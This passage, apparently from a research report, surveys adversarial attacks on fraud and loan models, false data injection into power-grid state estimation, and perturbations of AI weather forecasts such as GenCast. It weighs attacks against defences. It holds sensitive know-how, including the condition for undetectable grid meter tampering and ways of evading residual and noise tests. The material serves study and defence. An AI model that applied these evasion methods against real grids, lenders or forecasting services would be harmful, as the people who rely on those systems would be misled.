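He and colleagues judged the stealth of an attack by how far it moved a record, how many fields it changed and whether the result was a statistical outlier. These measures do not establish that a record is valid. Their Adult dataset stores eight categorical fields in 99 columns. Switching a field's category changes two columns, so a valid record can differ from the original in at most 16. PGD altered about half of the 99, so its typical output could not have been a real person's record.

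The other four methods almost always changed only numerical fields when they attacked neural networks. This avoids invalid category values but doesn't show whether an attacker could gain by claiming a different occupation or loan purpose. The Carlini and Wagner attack made the smallest changes and was the least reliable, sometimes doing barely better than random noise.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* keeps invalid records in the test but gives them less weight. Its software measures how far the altered records are from the originals, adds a penalty for invalid category values, and lowers the reported success rate if the total is too large. The tests used a tree-based model that detects network intrusions, so the results don't directly measure how vulnerable loan models are. An unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but the discount lowered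 its reported success rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that restored valid categories changed 42.9%, and the discount did not apply.

The model's overall robustness rating was 73 out of 100 when the researchers considered only the strongest unconstrained attacks, because the discount had removed most of those attacks' success. The rating was 13 when they considered the strongest attacks that respected the categories. The best of these, a method designed for tabular data, changed 89.2% of the predictions. Removing or discounting invalid records makes a robustness test more accurate only if the test also includes an attack that can produce valid ones. The software does not yet check rules between fields, so it would accept a loan with an impossible instalment.

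### Why tree models need black-box tests

Lenders and payment firms often use tree-based models such as XGBoost, and gradient attacks do not work on them. A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups using yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same score. Suppose one tree raises the risk score if income is below $50,000. Changing an applicant's income from $48,000 by a dollar does not change the score, so the gradient is zero. An attacker relying on the gradient would conclude that income made no difference, even though claiming another $2,000 would lower the score.

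A black-box attack can have the same problem if it estimates the gradient by making tiny changes. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested an XGBoost model that recognises phishing pages and was right 98.1% of the time on unaltered data. They averaged its accuracy under attack over a range of limits on how far each feature could change, up to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 98.0% against ZOO, which estimates gradients, and 36.2% against Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. Neither attack had to produce valid records, so the 36.2% figure shows how much ZOO missed but probably overstates the danger from real phishing pages.

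ZOO also failed completely against the intrusion detector described above, but Cartella and colleagues made it succeed against XGBoost on every loan application they tried. They changed the quantity that ZOO minimises, and larger steps may also have helped it cross the trees' split thresholds. The failure of one attack is therefore poor evidence that a tree model is safe.

*FraudBench* used Square Attack to compare its three models. Each cell lists the PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, followed by the PR-AUC after filtering out invalid records.

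| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranks last without the filter and first with it, so a bank choosing a model would reach opposite conclusions from the same attack. The filtered figures are a less reliable guide to security. For the neural network, they are almost identical to the scores on unaltered data, so the filtered ranking mostly reflects how well the models work when nobody attacks them.

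XGBoost did well on CCFD under Square Attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.774, but its PR-AUC was only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs the model's decisions but not its scores. On Lending Club, its PR-AUC under HopSkipJump was 0.185, close to the Square Attack result, but *FraudBench* ran that test with a single seed.

The benchmark enforced the rules only during gradient attacks, which cannot be used on XGBoost. It therefore gives no figure for how many valid, altered loan applications would fool the type of model a lender is most likely to use. Experiments by Cartella and colleagues suggest that such applications are easy to find, though the experiments used a small dataset and no rules between fields.

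### Which defences helped

*FraudBench* compared three defences with the undefended neural network. On the three datasets with rules, the altered records had to satisfy them, and the attack could not change the locked fields. The figures are again PR-AUC under attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
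| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training worked best where there were rules to enforce. On Lending Club, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's score on unaltered data. The defended model is still weak, because random ranking would score about 0.20.

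Clipping is a form of input validation based on z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. It moves any value more than three standard deviations away back to that limit. It had little chance of stopping this attack, which changed each numerical field by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so an ordinary income would still look ordinary. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping made matters worse, perhaps because genuine frauds often involve extreme amounts and clipping removed that evidence.

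The ensemble did well only on CCFD, where the result depends on about ten frauds. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030, slightly below the 0.035 expected from random ranking. A combination of averaged models therefore still needs to be tested.

### A budget that ignores money

*FraudBench* lets an attacker change each numerical field by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. In the Lending Club sample that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, that would be about $6,200 of annual income or $840 of loan amount. The benchmark treats these changes as equal, although overstating income by $6,200 has no drawback for the applicant unless the lender asks for a payslip, while requesting $840 less means receiving $840 less. *FraudBench* acknowledges that this limit leaves out the attacker's costs and profits.

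A borrower who asks for a loan of 9,500 instead of 10,000, and receives 9,500, has not falsified anything. The benchmark still counts the change as an attack, and it assumes that the smaller loan would default just as the larger one did. Some of its 2,832 successful attacks may therefore describe applicants who could honestly have asked for a different loan. A lender would want to separate these applicants from those who lied about their income.

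## How can false sensor readings pass a test of physical consistency?

Readings from an electricity grid have to obey the laws of circuits, just as a loan record has to obey rules such as the instalment formula. Control rooms run software that checks whether the readings do. This check works well against a broken meter, but it can fail completely when someone alters several meters in a coordinated way.

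The state of a grid is the set of voltages at its buses, the points where lines meet. Each voltage has a size and a phase angle, which describes its timing relative to a reference bus. Power flows along a line mainly because the angles at its two ends differ. Meters measure the flows, and software estimates the voltages from these readings, a step called state estimation. Operators use the result to plan for equipment failures and to decide how much each generator should produce, so an error can affect their decisions, as a false demand forecast can.

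The simplest version, which engineers call the DC model, treats the relationship as linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the n unknown state variables and e the meters' random errors. The matrix H depends on the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so no x fits all of them exactly. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes this sum as small as possible:

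J = Σ (zᵢ − (Hx̂)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

This is the weighted least-squares estimate. The residual is the difference between a reading zᵢ and the value implied by the estimate, and dividing by the meter's variance σᵢ² gives accurate meters more influence. If the errors follow a normal distribution, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator picks a threshold that J would exceed only, say, 5% of the time when the readings contain only ordinary measurement error, and treats any higher value as a sign of bad data.

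### Two meters on one quantity

Suppose two meters measure the flow on the same line. Both correctly read 100 megawatts, and each has a standard error of 2 megawatts. The estimate is the average of the readings. Two readings and one unknown leave one degree of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 3.84.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
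| 110 and 100 | 105 | +5 and −5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 110 and 110 | 110 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |

One false reading produces two residuals of 5, so J = 5²/2² + 5²/2² = 12.5. Two matching false readings shift the estimate to their own value and leave no residual, just as if the line really carried 110 megawatts. The test measures how much the readings disagree, which is only an indirect sign that they are wrong.

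An attacker who controls one meter can still shift the estimate slightly. Raising the meter's reading by d megawatts gives J = d²/8, so a change of up to about 5.5 megawatts passes the test and moves the estimate by up to 2.8 megawatts.

A third meter does not necessarily help. Suppose the readings are 110, 110 and 100, and only the last is genuine. The estimate is 106.7 and J is 16.7, well above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the test detects a problem. A traditional remedy is to discard the reading with the largest residual and run the test again. Here that removes the genuine reading, and the two false ones pass the test because they agree exactly.

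### From two meters to a network

In a triangle of three buses joined by identical lines, the flow on each line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its ends, so the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 plus the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 must equal the flow from bus 1 to bus 3. Readings of 40, 20 and 60 megawatts satisfy this rule. If an attacker raises only the first reading by 10, the readings no longer satisfy it and, with the same meter error of 2, J rises to 8.3. If the attacker also raises the third reading by 10, the readings become 50, 20 and 70, which satisfy the rule exactly but imply a larger angle at bus 1 than the real one.

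Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result, which they had first published in 2009. If the perturbation has the form a = Hc, where c is any list of errors in the state variables, then

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The altered readings are the ones the meters would have reported if the true state had been x + c instead of x. The estimate therefore shifts by c, and every residual stays the same. The test does not limit the size of c, although an experienced operator might notice an absurd value.

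Engineers already knew that several bad readings could be consistent with one another, and had developed methods for finding such readings. Liu and colleagues pointed out that these methods all relied on a large residual as the first sign of an error.

The attack can require few meters if the attacker chooses the right ones. In a simulated network of 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually give one state variable a chosen false value by controlling only 10 meters, because the voltage at a bus directly affects only nearby readings. But an attacker who controls an arbitrary set of meters can be certain of finding an undetectable perturbation only if the set is larger than the total number of meters minus the number of state variables, which means over 800 meters in this network.

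### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs H, or at least the part of it that covers the target. H changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also change the readings, either at the meters, which are often inside guarded substations, or on their way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that neither obtaining H nor changing the readings is easy. They added that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of attacks that rely on it.

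Some evidence suggests that the weakness exists in control software as well as in the equations. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which such an attack biased an estimate from state-of-the-art control software by more than 50% of its nominal value without triggering the alarm. The experiment tested the software and did not involve an intrusion into a working grid.

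The full model of a grid is nonlinear, which helps the operator. For example, a 1-ohm resistor gives off 100 watts when it carries 10 amperes and 121 watts when it carries 11, so an attacker who adds 1 ampere to the current reading must also add 21 watts to the power reading. If the true current is 5 amperes, the attacker must add only 11 watts. With a linear model, the same perturbation works in every state, but with a nonlinear model the attacker has to know the present state to calculate the right perturbation. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes this advantage and its limit, which is that an attacker who knows the operator's estimate of the state can pass the nonlinear test too.

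### The surface of possible readings

Geometry shows what the linear and nonlinear cases have in common. If the two meters' readings are plotted as a point, every unaltered pair without errors lies on the diagonal line where the readings are equal. The residual test measures the point's distance from that line. The pair (110, 100) lies off the line, while (110, 110) has moved along it, so its distance is still zero.

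For a whole grid, the line becomes a curved surface in a space with one dimension for each meter. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses this picture to define the limit of residual tests for the full nonlinear model. Any readings close enough to the surface pass, regardless of their source. The limit comes from the shape of the surface, so it doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows, though knowing more makes it easier to keep false readings on the surface.

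They tested the idea on six standard simulated networks with between 14 and 200 buses. Each network had 1,440 sets of simultaneous readings, with demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and 2% meter noise. The simulated attacker had past readings and knew the general form of the power-flow equations, but not the properties of the lines. They checked the altered readings with the chi-squared test and with a learned detector that flags readings it cannot reconstruct well. They set both to pass about 95% of unaltered readings.

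| Size of perturbation, relative to the standard one | Passed chi-squared test | Passed learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

At the standard size, the chi-squared test flagged 4.9% of the false snapshots, close to the 5% it would flag if nobody had touched the meters. At three times that size, it flagged 7.6%. An operator relying only on the number of alarms would need hundreds of snapshots to reliably distinguish that rate from 5%.

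The larger perturbations were easier to detect because the attacker's estimate of the surface was imperfect. The estimate got worse with fewer past readings, and the pass rate fell when Xiao and Weng cut the number of snapshots from 1,440 to 144. The pass rate also fell on the 14-bus network as the attacker lost access to meters, gradually at first and then sharply. Keeping old readings confidential therefore helps protect against the attack, although utilities increasingly send them to outside analytics firms.

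The result applies to tests that use only the size of the residual. A defender can still add information that the attacker cannot alter or does not have.

### Protecting a few meters

In the two-meter example, securing one meter is enough. If that meter keeps reporting 100, the attacker can no longer move both together, and the largest shift in the estimate that can pass is the 2.8 described above. The triangle needs two secure meters because it has two unknown angles. If only the meter between buses 1 and 2 is secure, an attacker can raise the other two readings by 10, and the resulting readings of 40, 30 and 70 still fit.

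Bi and Zhang report an earlier proof that securing a set of meters rules out every attack of the form Hc if and only if the operator could work out the state from those meters alone. The smallest set that protects the whole state has as many meters as there are unknowns, which can be several hundred on a large grid. Securing them may take guards, cameras or tamper-proof communications.

An operator with a limited budget can protect the state variables that matter most, such as those at heavily loaded substations. Choosing the wrong meters to secure, or securing them in a poor order during a long upgrade, can leave most of the grid exposed even after many meters are secure. Finding the smallest set of meters that protects a chosen group of variables is computationally hard. Bi and Zhang's approximate method handles a 300-bus network in seconds, while their exact method may take days.

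Unlike most detectors, this defence holds against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the perturbation to pass it, because knowing which meters are secure does not let the attacker change them. The proof assumes that the linear model holds and that those meters are in fact secure. It does not rule out errors small enough to look like noise.

### Changing the grid so that old knowledge fails

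An operator can also change H, which is called moving target defence. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust the line's reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle. Engineers install them mainly to steer power, but changing their settings from time to time also makes an attacker's model of the grid outdated.

Suppose the operator of the triangle halves the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2. Half the flow from 1 to 2, plus the flow from 2 to 3, must now equal the flow from 1 to 3. An attacker who still adds 10 megawatts to the first and third readings raises one side by 5 and the other by 10. With a meter error of 2 megawatts, the residual test would detect this in roughly 40% of snapshots, up from 5% before the change. If the attacker added 20 megawatts, the test would detect it in about 90%. The defence therefore detects large falsifications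 better than small ones, and 50% is a generous assumption for the size of the adjustment.

Bigger changes to the grid's reactances expose more attacks but generally cost more, because they move the grid further from the settings operators would otherwise use to minimise generation costs or power losses. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes this trade-off.

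The attacker may also learn the new settings. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) report that earlier research suggests hourly changes may be frequent enough to prevent this. But they warn that existing methods usually compute one best plan for each operating condition, so similar days bring similar settings, which an observer could learn. They propose a generative model that produces many good plans, so that the operator can vary the choice. In simulations of 118-bus and 300-bus networks, it found plans with a better balance of security and cost than existing methods did, and computed them about ten times faster. Their security score is calculated for an attacker who still relies on the old settings, so it does not measure how quickly an adaptive attacker could learn the new ones.

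### Looking for noise that is missing

Real meters almost never agree perfectly. Two meters with a standard error of 2 typically differ by about that much, so two readings of exactly 110 are suspiciously consistent. The standard test misses this because it only raises an alarm when J is too large.

In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) use this clue to detect attacks that replace real readings with a neural network's output. A network that learns to reproduce past readings picks up their predictable patterns but tends to average away random meter errors, which it cannot predict. The paper's test keeps the usual statistic J but adds a lower limit, so it flags a snapshot if J falls outside the middle 95% of its normal range.

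Both tests were run on nonlinear models of 14-bus and 118-bus networks, using demand data from Texas, 1% meter noise and three published attacks. The standard test caught between 1% and 5% of the false snapshots. The two-sided test caught 89% to 93% on the smaller network and 99% on the larger, and it wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine snapshots. On the larger network, the median J was 355 for genuine snapshots and between 8 and 16 for false ones.

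The results were weaker when the meter noise did not follow the simple pattern that such simulations usually assume. On the 14-bus network, for example, detection of one attack fell to between 70% and 88% when errors were correlated or more often extreme. Attackers gained little by stopping the neural network's training early, before the noise had disappeared. Detection fell to 61% at the worst point, but the standard test still caught many of the attacks at that point.

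Liu and colleagues did not study attackers who respond to the new test, and they left those who restore the normal noise for future work. The older attack passes the new test without any adaptation. Adding Hc to real readings preserves their noise, so J does not change and crosses neither limit. For example, if two untampered meters read 101 and 98, adding 10 to each gives 111 and 108, which still differ by 3.

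### Using the layout of the network

An attacker who has to infer H from past data will get it slightly wrong. Part of the perturbation then breaks the physical rules, and a defender who knows the grid better may find that part. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses operators' knowledge of which buses their lines connect. Every closed loop in the network gives a rule like the one for the triangle. The detector learns the exact form of each rule from past readings and checks new readings loop by loop, so it doesn't need precise values for the lines.

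They compared it with other detectors on four simulated networks, using four kinds of attack that need no prior knowledge of H. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the attacks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of false readings caught, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Network | Standard residual test | Rules learned from data alone | Loop detector |
|---|---|---|---|
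| 14 buses | 28–38% | 30–32% | 44–50% |
| 30 buses | 20–50% | 57–60% | 92–96% |
| 57 buses | 16–19% | 72–76% | 98–99% |
| 118 buses | 66–75% | 94–99% | 99–100% |

Knowing the layout helped most on the 30-bus and 57-bus networks. A detector that learned the rules from data alone did almost as well on the largest network. The loop detector did poorly on the smallest network, which has few loops. A neural network that tracks readings over time beat it there on two of the four attacks.

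One of the four attacks, which Li and colleagues designed themselves, is a weak test. They describe it as leaving the residual unchanged, but it pushes the readings further in the direction of their existing residual. By the algebra of the linear model, this enlarges the residual and barely changes the state estimate. The other three attacks come from earlier research.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, present a second detector in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*. It rescales past readings in a way that preserves the physical rules, then learns those rules from the readings without using the layout. The usual rescaling method, which standardises each meter's readings separately, distorts the rules. The attack in these tests makes small changes to the readings that correspond to large changes in the state. In one demonstration, the estimated states moved by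 more than 5% while the standard test raised no alarm.

The second detector found the attacks on linear models of the same four networks and also worked on nonlinear models, though its scores were noisier. It tolerated meter noise up to about 0.01 in grid engineers' normalised units, a level typical of modern instruments. On the 14-bus network, noise of 0.08 or more could hide a 5% shift in the state. Missing readings mattered less on larger networks. On the 118-bus network, F1 fell by less than 0.2 with up to 134 meters missing.

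These tests gave the attacker plentiful past data and, by default, control of every meter. The attacker was strong but not adaptive, as in the loop detector's tests. Both detectors respond only to the part of a perturbation that breaks the physical rules, and a perturbation of exactly the form Hc has no such part. The researchers calculate that the rule-breaking part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of snapshots the attacker has studied, so four times as much data would halve it.

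The tests also don't establish how often the detectors would raise false alarms in normal operation. Both detectors set their threshold by splitting a batch of readings into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, and treat the high-scoring group as false. Every batch in the experiments contained an attack. Without one, the same rule would still flag some readings, and the operator would have to check whether they indicated a real problem.

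## How far can altered observations change an AI weather forecast?

A weather service estimates the current state of the atmosphere from imperfect readings and starts its forecast from that estimate, so a false reading can affect predictions for other places and later days. In simulations, researchers have made tiny changes to the starting data that led AI models to predict extreme weather that never happened or miss extreme weather that did.

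### From observations to an ensemble

Weather stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites supply the observations. Satellites account for about 90% of the data, according to Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. A global model needs values on a regular grid, and observations rarely fall on its points. Data assimilation solves this by merging the observations with a short-range forecast, known as the background, into one estimate of the present state. For a single temperature, it amounts to choosing the x that minimises

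J(x) = (x − x_b)² / σ_b² + (y − x)² / σ_o²

Here x_b is the background, y is the observation, and σ_b and σ_o are the standard deviations of their errors. This is the weighted least-squares method used for power grids, with the forecast treated as an extra meter reading. If the background is 20°C with a standard error of 1°C, and a thermometer with a standard error of 2°C reads 23°C, the estimate is 20.6°C. If someone then heated the thermometer by 5°C, as someone may have done in Paris, the estimate would rise by only 1°C, and quality control might reject the reading before it was used.

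The result is an estimate of the atmosphere's state at each point on a grid. At one-degree spacing, the grid has 65,160 points and more than five million values, including temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. A traditional model calculates the next state from the laws of physics, while an AI model learns from past weather how one state tends to follow another. Google's GenCast takes two states 12 hours apart and predicts the state 12 hours after the second. It then uses that prediction as an input to the next step, so a two-day forecast takes four steps.

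GenCast starts each step from random noise, so every run gives a slightly different forecast. A set of runs, called an ensemble, serves as a set of scenarios. If a storm hits a city in three of five runs, a forecaster might put the chance at 60%. But all the runs use the same two initial atmospheric states, so an attacker who alters those states can shift every scenario at once.

### Why GenCast is hard to attack

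Imgrund and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a number to be minimised or maximised. To produce a false forecast of a gale in London, for example, the attacker would maximise the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the area. The attack follows the gradient of that number, as projected gradient descent does, and adjusts both input states over 50 rounds.

The gradient is difficult to calculate. GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather state by removing the noise in stages. It uses 40 stages for each forecast step, or 160 for a two-day forecast, and tracing the effect of every input value through all of them would take too much computing. The randomness is also a problem, because a perturbation that works for one draw of noise may fail for the next.

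Earlier attacks on diffusion models approximated the whole process with a single stage. The input can change the result a lot at an early stage but hardly at all at a late one, when little noise is left, so the gradient varies greatly with the stage chosen. Imgrund and colleagues used two stages for each forecast step, one from the noisy half of the process and one from the cleaner half, and drew new ones in every round. Without this two-stage approximation, the attack achieved only 59% of its full effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

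After each round, the attack brings the perturbation δ of each variable back within the budget:

Π(δ) = (δ − μ) · min(ε, σ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation across the whole grid. The first factor keeps the average change at zero, so the attack cannot simply raise temperatures everywhere. The second shrinks the perturbation if its standard deviation exceeds ε.

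### Inventing extreme weather

For their main test, Imgrund and colleagues randomly selected 100 sites from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a date in 2022 for each. The attack altered the inputs two days before the target time. They ran GenCast on a one-degree grid and took the median change across five ensemble members.

| Target | Average increase at the full budget | Noise needed for an extreme forecast |
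|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6°C | about 0.08% |
| Rain over 12 hours | 221 mm | under 0.05% |

The full budget was 0.25%, on a scale explained below. "Extreme" means a departure from the normal value for the date that an average place would exceed in about one year in a hundred. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) uses the same definition and gives a threshold for rain of about 67 mm in 12 hours.

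A wind increase of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) is close to hurricane force on its own. A forecast that is suddenly 24.6°C warmer would probably make a meteorologist suspicious, so an attacker might prefer a smaller change, just large enough to trigger a warning.

Two earlier attacks, designed for image generators and robots, did much worse than the new one. Neither reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the budget, and only one, DP-Attacker, reached it for temperature. The new attack needed more noise at sites far from the equator but still stayed within the budget there on average. Imgrund and colleagues suspect it needed more because the grid points crowd together towards the poles.

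### Hiding a real event

Concealing a disaster could do more harm than inventing one, because people would not evacuate. Imgrund and colleagues tried to conceal three past events by altering the inputs two and a half days before each peak.

Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020, and GenCast correctly predicted heavy rain when given the true data. With the altered data, its forecast no longer showed rain in the target region. The intermediate forecast steps showed the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before landfall, a sequence that a forecaster might well believe.

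The second test removed a 2006 European heat wave from the forecast. The attack targeted only the eastern part, but the heat also vanished from neighbouring areas. It also lowered temperatures too much, producing forecasts of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea in summer. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack aimed to move the storm in the forecast. It reduced the predicted wind near New Orleans and increased it at another site, and the forecast track shifted to that site. The predicted point of lowest air pressure, which marks the storm's centre, also moved, although the attack targeted only the wind.

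These three cases show that concealment is possible, but not how often it works. Ueyama and colleagues, who were looking for real interventions that could reduce dangerous rain, used the GenCast attack as a comparison on all 219 events in 2022 that met their definition of extreme rain. The attack reduced the forecast rain more than their own method did. Computing a perturbation took 14 seconds per event.

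Ueyama and colleagues also found the altered forecasts physically unrealistic. In cases from India and Mozambique, the rain almost vanished without any increase nearby, whereas their own method tended to move it into neighbouring areas. Differences between the tests may explain why the decline of Cyclone Amphan looked more believable. Ueyama and colleagues let the attack change only temperature and wind in one of the two input states, and gave it a single 12-hour step to take effect. Amphan had two and a half days, which gave the storm more time to fade plausibly.

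### What a budget of 0.25% means

Imgrund and colleagues wanted the budget to represent the influence of one satellite. About 100 satellites contribute to the assimilation system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), so the average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. To be cautious, they limited the increase in noise to 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They estimated the background error by comparing GenCast's 12-hour forecasts with the assimilated states that followed.

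The paper's summary describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. This is misleading if it suggests that the other 99.9% stay the same, because the attack can change every value on the grid by a small amount. The 0.1% seems to be rounded from the 0.08% noise level, which measures the size of the changes, not the number of values changed.

The phrase "increase in noise" is also ambiguous. Suppose the background error for temperature has a standard deviation of 1°C. If the perturbation itself is limited to 0.25% of that, its standard deviation is 0.0025°C. But if the total noise may rise by 0.25%, from 1°C to 1.0025°C, the perturbation can be much larger, because independent errors combine as squares:

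√(1.0025² − 1²) ≈ 0.07

The perturbation could then have a standard deviation of 0.07°C, or 7% of the background error. Ueyama and colleagues set the budget to 0.07 "in normalized units, following the original implementation". That fits the second reading, but they may have scaled the variables differently.

Even 7% is small, but it limits the change across the whole grid, not at any one point. If the attacker put the entire perturbation for one variable into 100 of the 65,160 points, the change at each could be 0.07 × √651.6, or about 1.8 times the normal background error. A local change that large might be visible. The comparison with one satellite is also rough, because a single satellite's influence is unlikely to take whatever pattern the attacker wants in every variable.

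### The detection test

To see whether a weather service could notice the attack, Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a chi-squared test, of the kind used on power grids, would find too much noise in the altered state. They assumed that the normal amount of noise never varied and that the service knew it exactly.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
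| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Added noise makes an alarm more likely, so a test that catches 0.20% of attacks must have a false-alarm rate below 0.20%. The power-grid tests described earlier allowed a rate of about 5%.

A less strict test would catch more attacks. If the wind attacks were all about equally strong and the test used the same false-alarm rate throughout, raising that rate to 5% would catch at least a quarter of them. At 5%, a service that assimilates data twice a day would get a false alarm about every ten days.

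The detection rates were measured on smaller perturbations than those that produced the most dramatic forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues tested detection on the least noise that would produce an extreme forecast, which for wind was about a third of the budget. The increase of 30.7 m/s used the full budget, and the concealment tests could use all of it too. DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold with noise that was within the budget on average, and the detection test caught it 45.85% of the time. Because the test considers only the amount of noise, it would probably catch the new attack at least as often if that attack used the full budget.

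That result also helps settle what the budget means. With five million values, chance alone makes the measured variance fluctuate by about 0.06%. If the budget means a perturbation of 0.25% of the background error, the variance would rise by only 0.0006%, too little for such a test to detect. If it means a 0.25% rise in total noise, the variance would rise by 0.5%. Only the second reading is compatible with catching nearly half of DP-Attacker's attempts.

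In practice, the test would work less well than these calculations suggest, because the real amount of noise changes with the weather and the available instruments, and a weather service does not know it to within half a percent. Imgrund and colleagues are therefore probably right that measuring the total noise will not stop the attack. A weather service could also check whether the observations follow the physical relationships between variables such as wind and pressure, which the attack's changes do not have to follow. Ueyama and colleagues found that these changes had unreasonable patterns across variables and heights. However, errors in real observations mean that they do not follow these relationships perfectly either, so a physical check would need some tolerance, which an attacker could try to exploit.

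### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The attack needs white-box access to compute gradients. This access is easier to get for weather models than for a bank's credit model because many leading weather models, including GenCast, have been published. Keeping a model secret would make the attack much harder. A black-box attack might need 1,000 queries, which would take 500 days on a service that produces one forecast every 12 hours. An attacker could instead train a copy on published forecasts, but Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow too because the attacker cannot choose the inputs.

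A more serious limitation is that the experiments altered the assimilated grid, while a real attacker would have to alter observations before assimilation. Satellites do not report a temperature for each grid point, so the attacker would have to work out which false measurements would produce the desired grid after quality control and merging with other data. Imgrund and colleagues reply that their perturbation budget is conservative, which supports the size of the changes but not the exact pattern that the attack depends on. They also reply that assimilation may soon become part of the AI model, which would let an attacker compute the necessary changes directly.

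The attacker must also act before the true states are known, so Imgrund and colleagues suggest computing the perturbation from an earlier forecast of those states. Any error in that forecast could weaken the perturbation's effect.

An attacker would also have to keep altering data until people had made their decisions, because a cyclone hidden from one forecast could reappear in the next, 12 hours later, in time for an evacuation. Imgrund and colleagues argue that having to do this repeatedly could even help the attacker, because assimilation carries earlier errors forward in the background forecast and the attacker could spread the perturbation over many smaller changes. They did not test this, and each new batch of unaltered observations would pull the estimate back towards the truth.

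A country that operates weather satellites would be better placed than an ordinary criminal to overcome these obstacles. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for a European Union programme, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) also consider it conceivable that a state would tamper with its own satellites. They knew of no such attack on an operating AI forecasting system and judge that one would take considerable expertise and sustained effort.

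Imgrund and colleagues conclude that large-scale use of AI weather models should wait unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Their experiments are strong evidence that GenCast is fragile, but much weaker evidence that someone with one satellite could exploit it. Weather services already use such models operationally. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, in February 2025 alongside its physics-based model.

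### Can a physics-based forecast catch the attack?

A service could run a physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts something extreme. AI models need much less computing power, and the service would keep most of that saving. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this would miss a concealed disaster, because the altered forecast shows ordinary weather and nothing triggers the second run. Even when the two models differ about a predicted storm, that does not prove an attack, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately.

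The first objection applies only to selective checks. A service that always runs both the AI model and the physics-based model can compare them on quiet days too, and would notice if only one predicted a cyclone. Running both takes more computing than running the AI model alone, but the difference is small for a service that still needs its physics-based model for other reasons.

The comparison works only if the same altered data do not mislead both models. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on physics-based models possible in principle but too slow and expensive in practice, whereas AI models are built to make gradients easy to compute. But adjoint models, which meteorologists have long used for data assimilation, can also trace a physics-based forecast's sensitivity back to its inputs. A perturbation designed for one model might also mislead the other.

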